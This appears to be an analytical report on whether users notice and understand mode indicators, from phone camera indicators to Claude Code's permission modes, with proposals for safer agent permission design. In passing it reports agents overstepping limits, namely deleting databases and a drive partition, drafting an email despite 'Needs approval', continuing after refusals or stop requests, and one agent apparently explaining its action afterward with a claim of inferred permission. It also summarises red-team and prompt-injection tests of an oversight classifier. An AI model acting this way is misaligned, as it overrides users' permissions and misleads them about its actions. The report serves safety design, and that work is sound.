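Most people missed an audible indicator in an earlier experiment, even though sound does not depend on where people are looking. *Aware* (2016) describes a test in which malicious software secretly took a photo while people browsed the web on a phone. The phone played its usual shutter sound, and only 18% of them correctly noticed it.

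### Signals that people did notice

After their laptop experiment, Portnoff and colleagues tested a much more prominent indicator, a translucent red camera symbol that filled the screen, blinked three times and shrank into a corner. The 81 new participants all watched a video for the computer task. Guerra and colleagues also made their phone indicator much more prominent. They used a pop-up with a red icon and a sentence naming the app that was using the camera or microphone, and red bands pulsed at the sides of the screen.

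| Situation | Noticed the standard indicator | Noticed the prominent indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop camera, watching a video | 15 of 37 (41%) | 41 of 44 (93%) |
| Laptop camera, working on paper | 2 of 37 (5%) | 26 of 44 (59%) |
| Hidden use of phone camera | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 (84%) |
| Hidden use of phone microphone | 4 of 19 (21%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |

These large improvements count against the idea that people will overlook any indicator unrelated to their task. Poor design partly explains the results for the small dot and light, as defenders of displays would argue.

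In the laptop experiment, the red symbol greatly improved noticing but not understanding, so measuring only noticing would have made it look more effective than it was. During the video, 11 of the 44 people who were shown the symbol (25%) reported that the camera had begun recording, compared with 14 of the 37 who had only the light (38%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Several people had seen the symbol but described it as red arrows or shapes.

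The phone pop-up stated in words what was happening. To answer correctly, participants had to recognise that the app had used the camera or microphone, so the result reflects both noticing and understanding. It is therefore the best evidence among these experiments that a well-designed indicator can work.

The experiment was still an easier test than everyday use. The researchers had shown participants the pop-up beforehand, and some participants had already taken part in the first phone experiment. Participants also saw the pop-up only a few times, whereas someone who saw it for every video call might learn to ignore it. The experiment did not test whether people would stop an app that was spying on them.

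### What people think a padlock means

Browser designers faced both problems with the padlock that marks a secure connection to a website. Portnoff and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, wrote that people tend not to notice the padlock. Those who do notice it often assume that the website itself is secure, though it refers only to the connection. People also do not change their behaviour when the padlock is missing.

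A more visible padlock could make the misunderstanding worse. A fraudulent website can also have a secure connection, and its padlock is then correct. But a person who trusts the site because of the padlock may be in more danger than one who never looks at it.

Knowledge may also affect whether people look at indicators. A review by Guerra and colleagues cites an eye-tracking study in which people with security expertise spent longer looking at security indicators. It also cites a 2005 study by Whalen and Inkpen, in which users tended to overlook a browser's security cues unless prompted.

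A user could misread the label on a private browsing window in a similar way. Private browsing stops the browser from keeping a history of the session on the device, but websites and whoever runs the network may still be able to record the visits. A user who knows that the window is private can therefore still misunderstand what it protects against.

### Protection without noticing

Other designs restrict access to the camera or the web page, so that less depends on an indicator. *Aware* describes a system that blocks any use of a phone's camera or microphone that isn't linked to a user's action. It would stop an app from secretly taking a photo while the user browses the web, even if the user wasn't paying attention. A malicious app could still try to exploit a genuine action, for instance by recording sound when the user presses a button to take a picture. In those cases, the system shows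 a message describing what the app is about to do, and the user has to notice and understand it.

EyeBit, a 2014 system that Guerra and colleagues mention, is meant to protect users from fraudulent websites. It withholds the boxes for entering passwords and other sensitive data until an eye tracker confirms that the user has looked at the web address. The user may still be unable to tell a false address from a real one.

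Laptop users can also cover the lens. Across the two laptop experiments, 167 participants knew whether their webcam had ever turned on unexpectedly, and 21 of them (about one in eight) said they covered it when they were not using it. A cover blocks the camera even if the light is broken or an attacker has disabled it, but users have to remember to close it after each call, and it doesn't stop the microphone from recording. *Smart Webcam Cover* (Do, Park and colleagues, 2021) explored an "intelligent" cover intended to be easier to use and trust.

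## Claude Code's permission modes: what the status bar shows and how each mode is entered

Coding agents also wait for the user's response before taking some actions. Anthropic's Claude Code runs in a command-line terminal and in code editors such as VS Code. When an action needs approval, Claude Code stops and displays a permission prompt. According to Anthropic, the prompt shows what Claude is about to do, followed by the user's options.

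The permission mode determines which actions Claude Code must ask the user to approve. If a programmer expects the agent to ask before running a command, but the current mode lets it run the command without asking, the programmer may discover the mistake only after the command has deleted something.

The modes change often. The details here come from the September and November 2026 versions of Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*.

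### Six labels

In the terminal, a status bar shows the active mode as a short label with a symbol.

| Label | Symbol | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode on | Pause | Reading files |
| Accept edits on | Double arrow | Reading and editing files, and common file commands, within the project |
| Plan mode on | Pause | Reading files, plus commands that a classifier approves if auto mode is available |
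| Auto mode on | Double arrow | Almost everything, unless the classifier blocks it |
| Don't ask on | Double arrow | Only what needs no approval or what the user has approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions on | Double arrow | Almost everything |

The classifier is a second AI model that reviews actions instead of the user. Even in bypass mode, a few actions, such as a command to delete the user's whole home directory, normally need the user's approval or are blocked.

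Some of these labels are easy to misread. In "don't ask" mode, Claude Code refuses anything that would normally need a prompt, although the name sounds like permission to act freely. The mode is meant for automated jobs with nobody there to answer. "Accept edits" also lets Claude delete files in the project. The double arrow appears beside both "don't ask", one of the strictest modes, and "bypass permissions", the loosest.

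The names of the modes also vary. The accept-edits mode is called "Edit automatically" in VS Code. Manual mode is called "Accept edits" in sessions that run on Anthropic's servers, because those sessions allow file edits in every mode. Settings files still use "default" for manual mode, although most new sessions no longer start in it.

### The ways into each mode

A user can change the mode during a session by pressing Shift+Tab or, in some cases, by answering a prompt. When a session starts in the terminal, Claude Code sets the mode from a flag, an option typed with the start-up command. If there is no flag, it uses the mode given in the settings files, or a built-in default if they don't specify one.

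| Mode | Shift+Tab | Start-up flag | Settings file | Answer to a prompt | Built-in default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Yes | Yes | Any | Approving a plan and choosing to review each edit | Scripted runs, and sessions where auto mode is unavailable |
| Accept edits | Yes | Yes | Any | Approving a plan when auto mode is unavailable | No |
| Plan | Yes, or by typing "/plan" | Yes | Any | No | No |
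| Auto | If available | Yes | The user's or the administrator's | Approving a plan or a shell command | Interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code |
| Don't ask | No | Yes | Any | No | No |
| Bypass | Only if enabled when the session started | Yes | The user's or the administrator's | Approving a plan, if bypass was enabled at the start | No |

Some answers to permission prompts both approve an action and change the mode. In manual and accept-edits modes, the prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A user who selects it approves that command and no longer sees most prompts for later ones.

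Approving a plan always changes the mode, but the new mode depends on the session. One option normally switches to auto mode, but it switches to accept edits if auto is unavailable, and to bypass if the user started the session with bypass enabled. The option's wording changes too, and the bypass version puts the mode's name in capitals. That should help anyone who reads it, but a user who has learned to choose the same option every time may not read it.

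The built-in default sets the mode without any action from the user. In the September version, the default depended on the subscription, the provider and whether Claude Code had fetched certain settings from Anthropic, so the first session after an installation or upgrade could start in manual mode and the next in auto without the user changing anything. A user who had checked the label in the first session had little reason to check it again. However, Claude Code shows a notice the first time the default starts a session in auto mode.

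### Two presses from plan to auto

In April 2025, Shift+Tab switched automatic approval of file edits on and off, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026). It now cycles through as many as five modes.

Suppose a user starts a session in manual mode, with both auto and bypass available. Each press of Shift+Tab moves the session on by one mode:

1. accept edits
2. plan
3. bypass permissions
4. auto
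5. manual again

When bypass is available, going from plan to auto takes two presses because the session passes through bypass first. Otherwise it takes one. Someone used to one press could therefore end up in bypass while believing the session is in auto.

The status bar would correctly show "bypass permissions on", but Claude's behaviour might not reveal the mistake for a long time, because Claude works with few interruptions in either mode. The behaviour differs only when Claude attempts something the classifier would have blocked, which runs in bypass mode. The 747 pilots in VNAV ALT had a similar problem until their descent was due.

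Even a user who presses the key twice, as intended, briefly puts the session in bypass mode. If Claude is working at the time, it could start an action between the two presses, and that action would run immediately.

Users can create this situation while trying to be cautious. One start-up flag makes bypass available without switching it on, in case they need it later, but the flag also places bypass between plan and auto in the cycle. A separate command for bypass would be safer, because moving it elsewhere in the cycle would only put it on the way to a different mode.

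One press returns the session from auto to manual mode, but returning from accept edits takes four in this example. The cycle has no equivalent of vi's Escape key, which always led to the same mode.

Shift+Tab also approves a plan when pressed at an approval prompt. In its September documentation, Anthropic told users to press Shift+Tab again to leave plan mode without approving anything. In the November version, it limited this instruction to times when no approval prompt is open. If one is open, users should press Escape first.

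A user who wants to abandon a plan could therefore approve it by accident, and Claude would begin editing files. The knock on the go-around switch at Houston was a similar accident. "Plan mode on" would be correct until the key press, but it would not show that the key's function had changed. The prompt is a clue, but it could appear just as the user reaches for the key.

### What a correct label leaves open

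The effect of plan mode depends on how the user started the session. Claude is supposed to study the project and propose changes without making them. The November documentation describes three cases:

| Session | Shell commands during planning | File edits during planning |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive terminal session with bypass available | Run without a prompt or classifier review | Run without a prompt if Claude attempts them |
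| Auto mode available, with its default planning setting | The classifier approves or blocks them | Blocked |
| Neither of these | Commands that do more than read need the user's approval | Blocked |

In the first case, Claude still has an instruction not to edit, but Claude Code does not enforce it. "Plan mode on" therefore shows what Claude has been told to do, much as the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve. The user sees no difference between the three cases unless Claude disobeys the instruction, in which case the file changes while the status bar still shows a pause symbol.

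Users can also change what a mode does by writing permission rules that allow, block or require a prompt for particular commands. Rules that block a command apply in every mode. A rule that allows a command removes its prompt in manual mode, so Claude can run that command without asking while the status bar shows "manual mode on".

Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of people actively using the terminal version in June had created a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Claude can therefore run nearly any command without asking in manual mode for about 48% of active terminal users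 in the first case, or about 24% in the second.

For these users, auto mode can be stricter than manual mode. Claude Code suspends the broadest rules when a session enters auto and restores them when it leaves. A Python command that runs without review in manual mode would go to the classifier in auto. A user who switches from auto to manual to get closer supervision before a delicate task could therefore end up with less supervision.

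A sandbox is a separate protection that uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses a command can reach. If a user in manual mode turns on a setting that approves sandboxed commands automatically, the status bar still shows "manual mode on", but many commands run without a prompt. These commands can do less damage outside the project than unsandboxed ones, but they can still delete the project's folder.

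The meaning of a label can also change when the software does. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic changed auto and bypass modes so that add-ons written by Claude turn on without user approval. A user who knew what "auto mode on" meant a week earlier would have had to read the release notes to learn of the change.

### When the label was wrong

Claude Code has also displayed incorrect modes. Its Remote Control feature lets people follow a session running on their computer from a phone or web browser. Before version 2.1.202, some of these sessions did not report their mode, so the phone could show the wrong one. Anthropic says that only the label was affected and that permission prompts still followed the session's actual mode.

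One mismatch remained in September. Remote Control never reports bypass mode, so if someone switches to that mode in the terminal, the phone keeps showing the earlier one. A person checking the phone from another room could see "Manual" and conclude from the lack of prompts that Claude had not tried anything risky. Understanding the modes better would not help, because the phone's display does not change.

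Users of Cursor, another coding agent, have described mismatches between the displayed mode and the assistant's behavior on its forum. In *Mode dropdown shows Agent but assistant is stuck in Plan/Ask mode*, a user reports that they selected "Agent", the mode for making changes, but the assistant kept refusing to edit because it was supposedly still planning. This fault wastes the user's time but doesn't change any files.

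The mismatch in *PLAN mode UI button auto-switches to AGENT, chaos ensues* was more dangerous. The user had chosen plan mode and was discussing a deployment script when the agent edited files and carried out destructive operations, although its reminders still indicated that it was planning. The user thought the mode indicator had switched to "agent" by itself. However, the user had told the agent to "just put the sed commands in the deploy-local script", which the agent could have taken as a request to edit.

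Both posts are anecdotes, and neither concerns Claude Code. They don't show whether the software, the agent or an unnoticed key press caused the mismatch, or how often such mismatches occur. They do suggest that a developer investigating one should record the mode on the screen, the instruction given to the agent and the permissions the software enforced.

### Restrictions on entering auto and bypass

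Most of the restrictions on changing modes apply to bypass mode. A user cannot switch to it in a session that started without it enabled. VS Code users must turn on a setting before bypass mode appears in the menu. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in bypass mode with administrator privileges unless it detects that it is running in a sandbox.

The first time someone starts an interactive session with bypass enabled, Claude Code displays a warning and asks them to accept responsibility for unchecked actions. It closes if they decline; otherwise it saves their answer and skips the warning in future. The saved answer shows that the user once agreed to the risks, but they get no warning if they enter bypass mode months later by pressing Shift+Tab once too often.

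Other restrictions protect users from settings they did not write. Programmers often download projects that include a settings file, and a malicious file could start Claude Code in a permissive mode, so Claude Code ignores auto and bypass when a project's settings specify them. Sessions on Anthropic's servers also ignore bypass in settings files.

If the rule for auto works as documented, a project's settings can cause auto to replace the user's choice of mode, even though project settings aren't allowed to select auto. Suppose the user's settings select manual mode and the project's settings select auto. The project's file normally takes priority, so Claude Code tries "auto" and rejects it. It then uses the built-in default, which is now auto for interactive sessions, instead of returning to the user's choice.

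This gap was harmless when the built-in default was manual. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found a similar gap between two of its rules in 2009. Returning to the user's own setting would close the gap in Claude Code. Claude Code already starts the session in manual mode when a request for bypass is rejected.

Administrators can disable auto or bypass mode for everyone in an organisation. If an administrator disables auto mode during a session, Claude Code exits auto mode when the new setting arrives and displays the reason. Before version 2.1.251, the session could stay in auto mode until it ended.

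Claude has little control over the mode, and users cannot change it by asking Claude in the chat. In auto mode, the classifier blocks Claude from sending keystrokes to its own terminal window, which could otherwise let it press Shift+Tab.

Claude Code can make one temporary change to how it handles permissions without a command from the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user again. This increases supervision, and the prompt alerts the user to the change. But approving the action also resumes auto mode, so a user who wanted to allow only that action must also switch modes.

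### How auto mode became easier to enter

Auto mode was originally opt-in. Anthropic released it as a research preview in the week of 23–27 March 2026. According to the launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, terminal users had to start with a special flag before they could reach the mode with Shift+Tab. Users of VS Code and the desktop app had to turn on a setting.

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) reports that version 2.1.111, released on 16 April, removed the flag requirement for auto mode. The entry does not make clear whether users had also needed to confirm the switch to auto mode before then. By September, the documentation stated that Shift+Tab switched to auto mode without a confirmation prompt.

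On 14 August, auto became the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions. Later versions extended this to interactive sessions on every plan and provider, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules. Auto was now the starting mode for many users who, less than five months earlier, would have had to request it.

People who had already chosen another default kept it, although some were asked once whether to switch. For everyone else, the main safeguard against missing the change was the notice. It appears once in the terminal, at the top of a session, but stays in VS Code until the user dismisses it, so a distracted user is more likely to see it there.

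### What users approved

Anthropic justified the new default partly with data on how people used the old one. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and warned of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop paying close attention to them. The August announcement reported that users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of plans.

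The same announcement reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass, and that 62% of users had used bypass or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command.

These figures record users' choices and don't measure mode confusion. A session can start in bypass only if somebody has used a flag or changed a setting, so many of those users presumably wanted it. But a setting stays in effect even if the person who changed it months earlier has forgotten it. To measure confusion, researchers would have to interrupt users, ask which mode they were in and what Claude could do in it, and compare the answers with the session's actual mode and permissions.

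A high approval rate is also weak evidence of inattention. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97. People may reject plans more often because they read them more closely, as Anthropic suggests. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a revision, and there is usually less to discuss about a single command.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring.

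| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The prompts correctly displayed the dangerous command and required an answer before it could run, yet most testers approved it. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

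The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that people don't always consider an action when asked about it, so a user can know that manual mode is active, receive every prompt and still get little protection.

### Why Anthropic made auto the default

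The company argued that auto mode was at least as safe as the way people typically used prompts, and would let Claude work longer without interruption. It reported that among its business customers, people using auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review. They may already have been more productive, so the mode did not necessarily cause the whole difference.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. It used a model to rate how harmful each session was and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. By these ratings, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't requested. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

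Outside testers tried to defeat the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which hostile text in a web page or file tries to take control of an agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent models in bypass mode, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks, and the test shows little about what auto mode added.

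Anthropic's engineering account also included a less favourable test, using 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. When it missed one, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

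Auto mode is therefore easiest to defend for people who would otherwise approve prompts by habit or use bypass. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. To do so, a user on the new default must notice that the session is in auto mode, switch to manual mode, and check that their own permission rules do not remove the prompts they expect.

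## Which findings carry over to displays of an AI agent's permissions

Researchers have asked users of AI agents how well they understand the agents and have recorded which actions users approve. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 did not test whether users knew, at a given moment, what their agent could do without asking. Applying the findings about pilots and plant operators to permission displays is therefore an inference, safer for some findings than for others.

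### What recent studies measured

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who used agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, followed by a survey of 115 practitioners. In the survey, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agent did, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The study did not check either group's answers against what the agents did. Of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time.

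One interviewee was debugging with Codex in a mode where it was supposed to ask permission, and refused several of its requests. Codex then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found a permitted way to do the job or a way around the refusals, and a label reading "ask first" would not have shown which.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action and blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. Another decided only on actions that an AI reviewer passed to them and blocked 54%. A third set standing rules beforehand and blocked 40%. Yet participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

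Some participants may have wanted the extra actions. When asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm a flight, they did so 98 of 109 times. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment had ended. Even so, the results give reason not to use people's sense of control as a measure of what they know.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 public incidents, some under several headings. In 38, users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. In 261, the agent went beyond what users understood they had delegated. The counts include only incidents that reached public databases, so they don't measure how often such failures happen. The reports also seldom recorded approval settings consistently, so they cannot show how many users were mistaken about the mode.

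### How the settings differ

Pilots and reactor operators train on a particular type of machine and usually work in crews. Someone using an agent often has no such training and no colleague watching. The findings about missing knowledge therefore apply more strongly to agent users. If professional 747 pilots could misunderstand VNAV ALT, an untrained user could easily misunderstand "don't ask". Call-outs and independent verification apply less because they need a second person.

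Wang and colleagues describe a Cursor coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Pilots in simulators often took longer than that to look at a changed mode label, so the findings about late noticing matter even more for agents. An aircraft keeps moving while its crew responds to a prompt, but an agent can usually wait for an answer, so the main objection to entry controls in a cockpit is weaker for agents.

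A flight crew watches one aircraft, but a programmer may run several agents in different windows and modes. One of Salerno's interviewees said it was impossible to tell what subagents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a task, were doing. Digital control rooms in nuclear plants have a similar problem when a controller left in manual mode disappears from the screen. The nuclear findings about hidden modes therefore apply better here than the cockpit figures on how often pilots look at a label that is always in view.

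An agent's behaviour reveals some modes better than others. If it stops to ask permission, the user learns that the mode is restrictive, but if it keeps working, it may be in a permissive mode or may not have needed permission yet. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that users built their understanding from outcomes rather than from clear cues. Users who rely on outcomes may discover a permissive mode only after something has gone wrong. The VNAV ALT result is especially applicable here because the aircraft gave no early sign of its mode either.

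Many of an agent's mistakes are easier to undo than a pilot's. A programmer can often restore edited code from version control, so noticing the mode late may do little harm. The aviation findings apply less to such edits, but they apply fully to irreversible actions. In one incident in Wang's collection, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing a single project's cache, and recovery largely failed. Revoking an agent's access also cannot recall information it has already sent, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out.

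### Codex, ChatGPT and permissions that come back

Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They granted permissions, gave the agents tasks under different settings, and then tried to revoke what they had granted.

Codex asked the user for permission by default. A visible setting, initially off, let an AI reviewer approve actions instead, and users could turn it off again at any time. The setting applied to every tool in the session, so users could not choose AI review for only some tools. Salerno and colleagues add that Codex distinguishes approving one action from granting broader permission for a session or longer. A user can therefore widen its permissions by changing a setting or by answering a prompt.

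In chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action covered by a permission setting. In agent mode, it controlled a remote browser, and the researchers found no way to set permissions for that browser or approve its actions. It opened Gmail there without the permission it needed elsewhere. Choosing agent mode widened ChatGPT's permissions, with no separate grant that could lapse. A user could therefore see an accurate mode name and still not know that approval no longer applied.

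Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The researchers reproduced this at least three times. When they asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request. A user who read and understood the setting could still have been wrong about what Claude would do.

In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, a new session started without the earlier session's access to files, but an old session regained its access when the user reopened it. The researchers found no way to revoke that access within the app. A user who reopened an old session to look something up could therefore also restore the agent's permission to delete files.

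These observations are of closed products that change often, so they may not describe current versions. They still show why a user needs to know how long a permission lasts as well as whether it is active.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The effects of a display and an entry control can be compared with a simple formula:

wrong-mode actions = unintended entries × share not noticed × consequential actions before correction.

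Suppose that, in 1,000 sessions, users enter a permissive mode by accident 20 times. They fail to notice half of these entries, and in those cases the agent takes an average of three consequential actions before somebody corrects the mode. The total is 20 × 0.5 × 3 = 30 consequential actions in the wrong mode. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

A better display might halve the share of unintended entries that users miss. A confirmation prompt might stop 80% of them when people read it, but none when they don't.

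| Design | Unintended entries | Share not noticed | Actions before correction | Wrong-mode actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 20 | 50% | 3 | 30 |
| Better display | 20 | 25% | 3 | 15 |
| Confirmation that everyone reads | 4 | 50% | 3 | 6 |
| Better display and confirmation that everyone reads | 4 | 25% | 3 | 3 |
| Confirmation that 70% accept unread | 15.2 | 50% | 3 | 22.8 |
| Better display and confirmation that 70% accept unread | 15.2 | 25% | 3 | 11.4 |

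The confirmation is much better than the display if everyone reads it, but worse if 70% of people accept it without reading it. With these numbers, the two are equal when 37.5% accept it without reading it.

Even the last row's figure of 15.2 remaining entries may be too low. Of these, 14 come from people who did not read the confirmation, and those people may also be more likely to miss the display. The formula also assumes that anyone who notices the mode corrects it before the agent does anything consequential, but with a fast agent, noticing after ten seconds may be too late.

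People have an understandable reason to stop reading the confirmation. If users enter the permissive mode deliberately 500 times and by mistake 20 times in the same 1,000 sessions, the confirmation appears 520 times, and only one in 26 of those prompts interrupts a mistake.

### Measures that could reduce wrong-mode actions

Users can't rely on a mode's name to know what an agent may do when their own rules, a sandbox or an earlier approval changes its permissions. A display of effective permissions would combine these and show the result, such as "Can delete project files without asking". Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend showing the current mode, how it works, its goals and what will cause it to change. They drew their guidelines from 120 articles and revised them after feedback from practitioners,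 but say that the guidelines still need empirical evaluation. The best evidence for plain wording still comes from the phone pop-up that named the app using the camera or microphone.

Such a display would be hard to keep accurate. Yan also built software in which a language model sorted agents' tools into categories such as spending or deleting. When Yan simulated rules that blocked whole categories, the software let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A permission display based on the same sorting could wrongly show that an agent had to ask before deleting. If an AI reviewer decides on each action separately, the display cannot list in advance everything that will run.

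The display would also have to be short. In Salerno's survey, 57.9% wanted lasting information or logs, but 42.1% sometimes read less of the agent's reasoning, or skipped it, because they were short of time, tired or overloaded. A line showing whether the agent can delete, spend or send would be a more realistic start than a complete list of permissions.

A signal at the moment of action would help people who had stopped thinking about the mode. If the action were irreversible, the signal would need to come first, perhaps with a ten-second delay in which the user could cancel. The cancel button would also have to stop the agent. In another incident described by Wang and colleagues, an OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails after its user repeatedly told it to stop.

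*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) distinguishes users who watch an agent's progress from those who step away while it works in the background. A delay before the agent acts would protect only the users who watch. For those who step away, the agent would have to wait for approval before taking an irreversible action or postpone it until they returned.

Confirming only when permissions widen would avoid many unnecessary prompts. Let *A* be the set of actions that currently run without asking, and *B* the set that would do so after the change. The software would ask for confirmation only if

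*B* \ *A* ≠ ∅,

which means that *B* contains at least one action that is not in *A*. This resembles the nuclear rule that restricts moves towards power but not shutdowns. The comparison has to use effective permissions, because Claude Code's manual mode can allow some commands that its auto mode would review.

The prompt should state what the agent would newly be able to do. Some people would still accept it without reading it. Yan's participants approved between 40% and 67% of prompts for unrequested actions, depending on the design. But each of those prompts concerned a single action, and people might be more careful with a rare prompt that affects a whole session.

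Unlike confirmation, automatic expiry covers the case where a user widens permissions on purpose and then forgets. The wider permissions could end when the task does, after an hour, or when the session closes. Expiry is itself an automatic mode change, but it reduces what the agent can do, and the user will notice it at the next permission prompt. The main drawback is that a long job might stop while the user is asleep.

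Limits on use are harder to enforce when agents delegate work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes an agent that passes a single-purchase permission to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one item. The system needs to check the remaining quantity and reserve the item in one indivisible step. Otherwise, both agents could buy it, and a display reading "one purchase allowed" would show each agent's limit correctly but understate the total number of purchases they could make for the user.

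Fewer modes would give users less to learn and fewer settings to confuse. But Wang and colleagues argue that users need more options in between approving everything and delegating everything. If designers remove the intermediate modes, users may write their own exceptions, which act as unlabeled modes. A small set of modes would work best if the display also showed any exceptions.

### Checking every transition

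Designers can also look for confusing mode changes before anyone uses the system. They describe the software as a set of states, with rules for how each input changes the state, and list properties that should always hold. In model checking, a program explores every reachable state and looks for a sequence of inputs that breaks a property. In theorem proving, the designers prove that the properties follow from the rules.

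A team from NASA's Langley Research Center and the avionics company Rockwell Collins applied both methods to a simplified flight guidance system for a regional jet. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl published the work in 2003. According to Rosenkrans, the team did only a partial analysis but found hidden modes, inputs that the system ignored, unintended side effects, missing feedback about the current mode, and surprising ways into and out of unusual modes.

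In 2007, a Boeing 737 was turning to an assigned heading when it flew into another aircraft's wake, and its autopilot guidance changed from following the heading to control wheel steering. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control corrected their course, which was off by about 70 degrees. Training people to check their own selections would not have covered this change, because neither pilot had selected the new mode.

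An agent's permission logic could be small enough to check completely. Imagine a system with six modes in which bypass may or may not be available, auto may or may not be available, and an approval prompt may or may not be open. That makes at most 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 states. With ten possible inputs, there are 480 cases to check. Useful properties might include:

- one key always leads to the most restrictive mode
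- switching between two modes never passes through one that is more permissive than both
- a key that changes the mode never also approves a plan

Claude Code's documented mode controls would fail all three. The analysis would show this without an experiment, but not how many users would be confused about the mode or whether they would notice the label. It also would not cover an AI reviewer's judgements, which do not follow a small set of rules.

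Checking the model is only useful if the finished software follows it. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for agents. Eleven used formal methods to specify permissions, but none came with a proof that the software enforcing them was correct. Michael and Roesner think such a proof is worth attempting because the enforcement code is a relatively small part of an agent.

### Boeing's seven modes

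Boeing's researchers tried to remove the complexity rather than analyse it. Their proposed seven-mode system used the same modes and controls for approach, landing, go-around and taxiing as for the rest of the flight. Each automated method of flying would match a way pilots fly by hand. The researchers also wanted rare tasks to be as simple as common ones.

The new display would show whether the aircraft was following the programmed flight plan or targets set on the control panel. A preview line would show a new target before it took effect. At Strasbourg, a preview of the descent path might have revealed the difference between 3.3 degrees and 3,300 feet per minute while the aircraft was still level, if the captain had looked at it.

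An agent's designer could copy these ideas by naming modes after their effects and previewing the effect of a mode change. "Edits files, asks before everything else" is longer than "accept edits", but leaves the user less to remember. The label would also have to be true in every session. Rosenkrans reports no trial comparing the seven-mode design with a conventional cockpit, so the case for it is based on reasoning rather than measured errors.

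### A test of what users know

A designer could test a permission display by asking users, shortly after a mode change, whether the agent's next action will run without asking them. Participants would work on an ordinary programming task in a disposable copy of a project. Some would change the mode with a key, some by approving a plan, and others would start a session in a new default. A few minutes later, the software would freeze just before an action, hide the display and ask:

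"The agent is about to delete the folder 'build'. Will it ask you first?"

Participants could answer that the agent would ask first, run the command or refuse to run it, or that they did not know. The researchers would compare each answer with what the agent was about to do. The most dangerous mistake is to expect a prompt when the command will run without one, so they should count it separately from expecting the command to run when the agent will ask, which mostly wastes time. They should also include similar numbers of actions that would run, be blocked or need approval, so that participants could not score well by always giving the same answer.

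The display would then reappear, and participants could change their answers. Those who correct a wrong answer probably missed or forgot the mode, while those who are still wrong after looking again probably misunderstand the display. The cruise event in the 747 simulator could not distinguish between these two failures.

To compare remedies, designers could divide participants at random among four versions:

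| | No confirmation | Confirmation when permissions widen |
|---|---|---|
| Mode name only | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Effective permissions | Version 3 | Version 4 |

The main comparison should count only each person's first answer, because people learn to watch the display once they have been asked about it. The test therefore needs a fairly large number of people. If 30% made the dangerous mistake with one version and 15% with another, researchers would need about 118 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. These error rates are again invented, and a small pilot study could replace them with measured ones.

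The test should include experienced users and people running several sessions, since both groups may stop checking the mode. Some participants should return after a few weeks, when the confirmation has become familiar. In a final trial, the researchers could leave the agent in the wrong mode without asking the participant anything, and record whether the participant corrects the mode before the agent reaches the folder.
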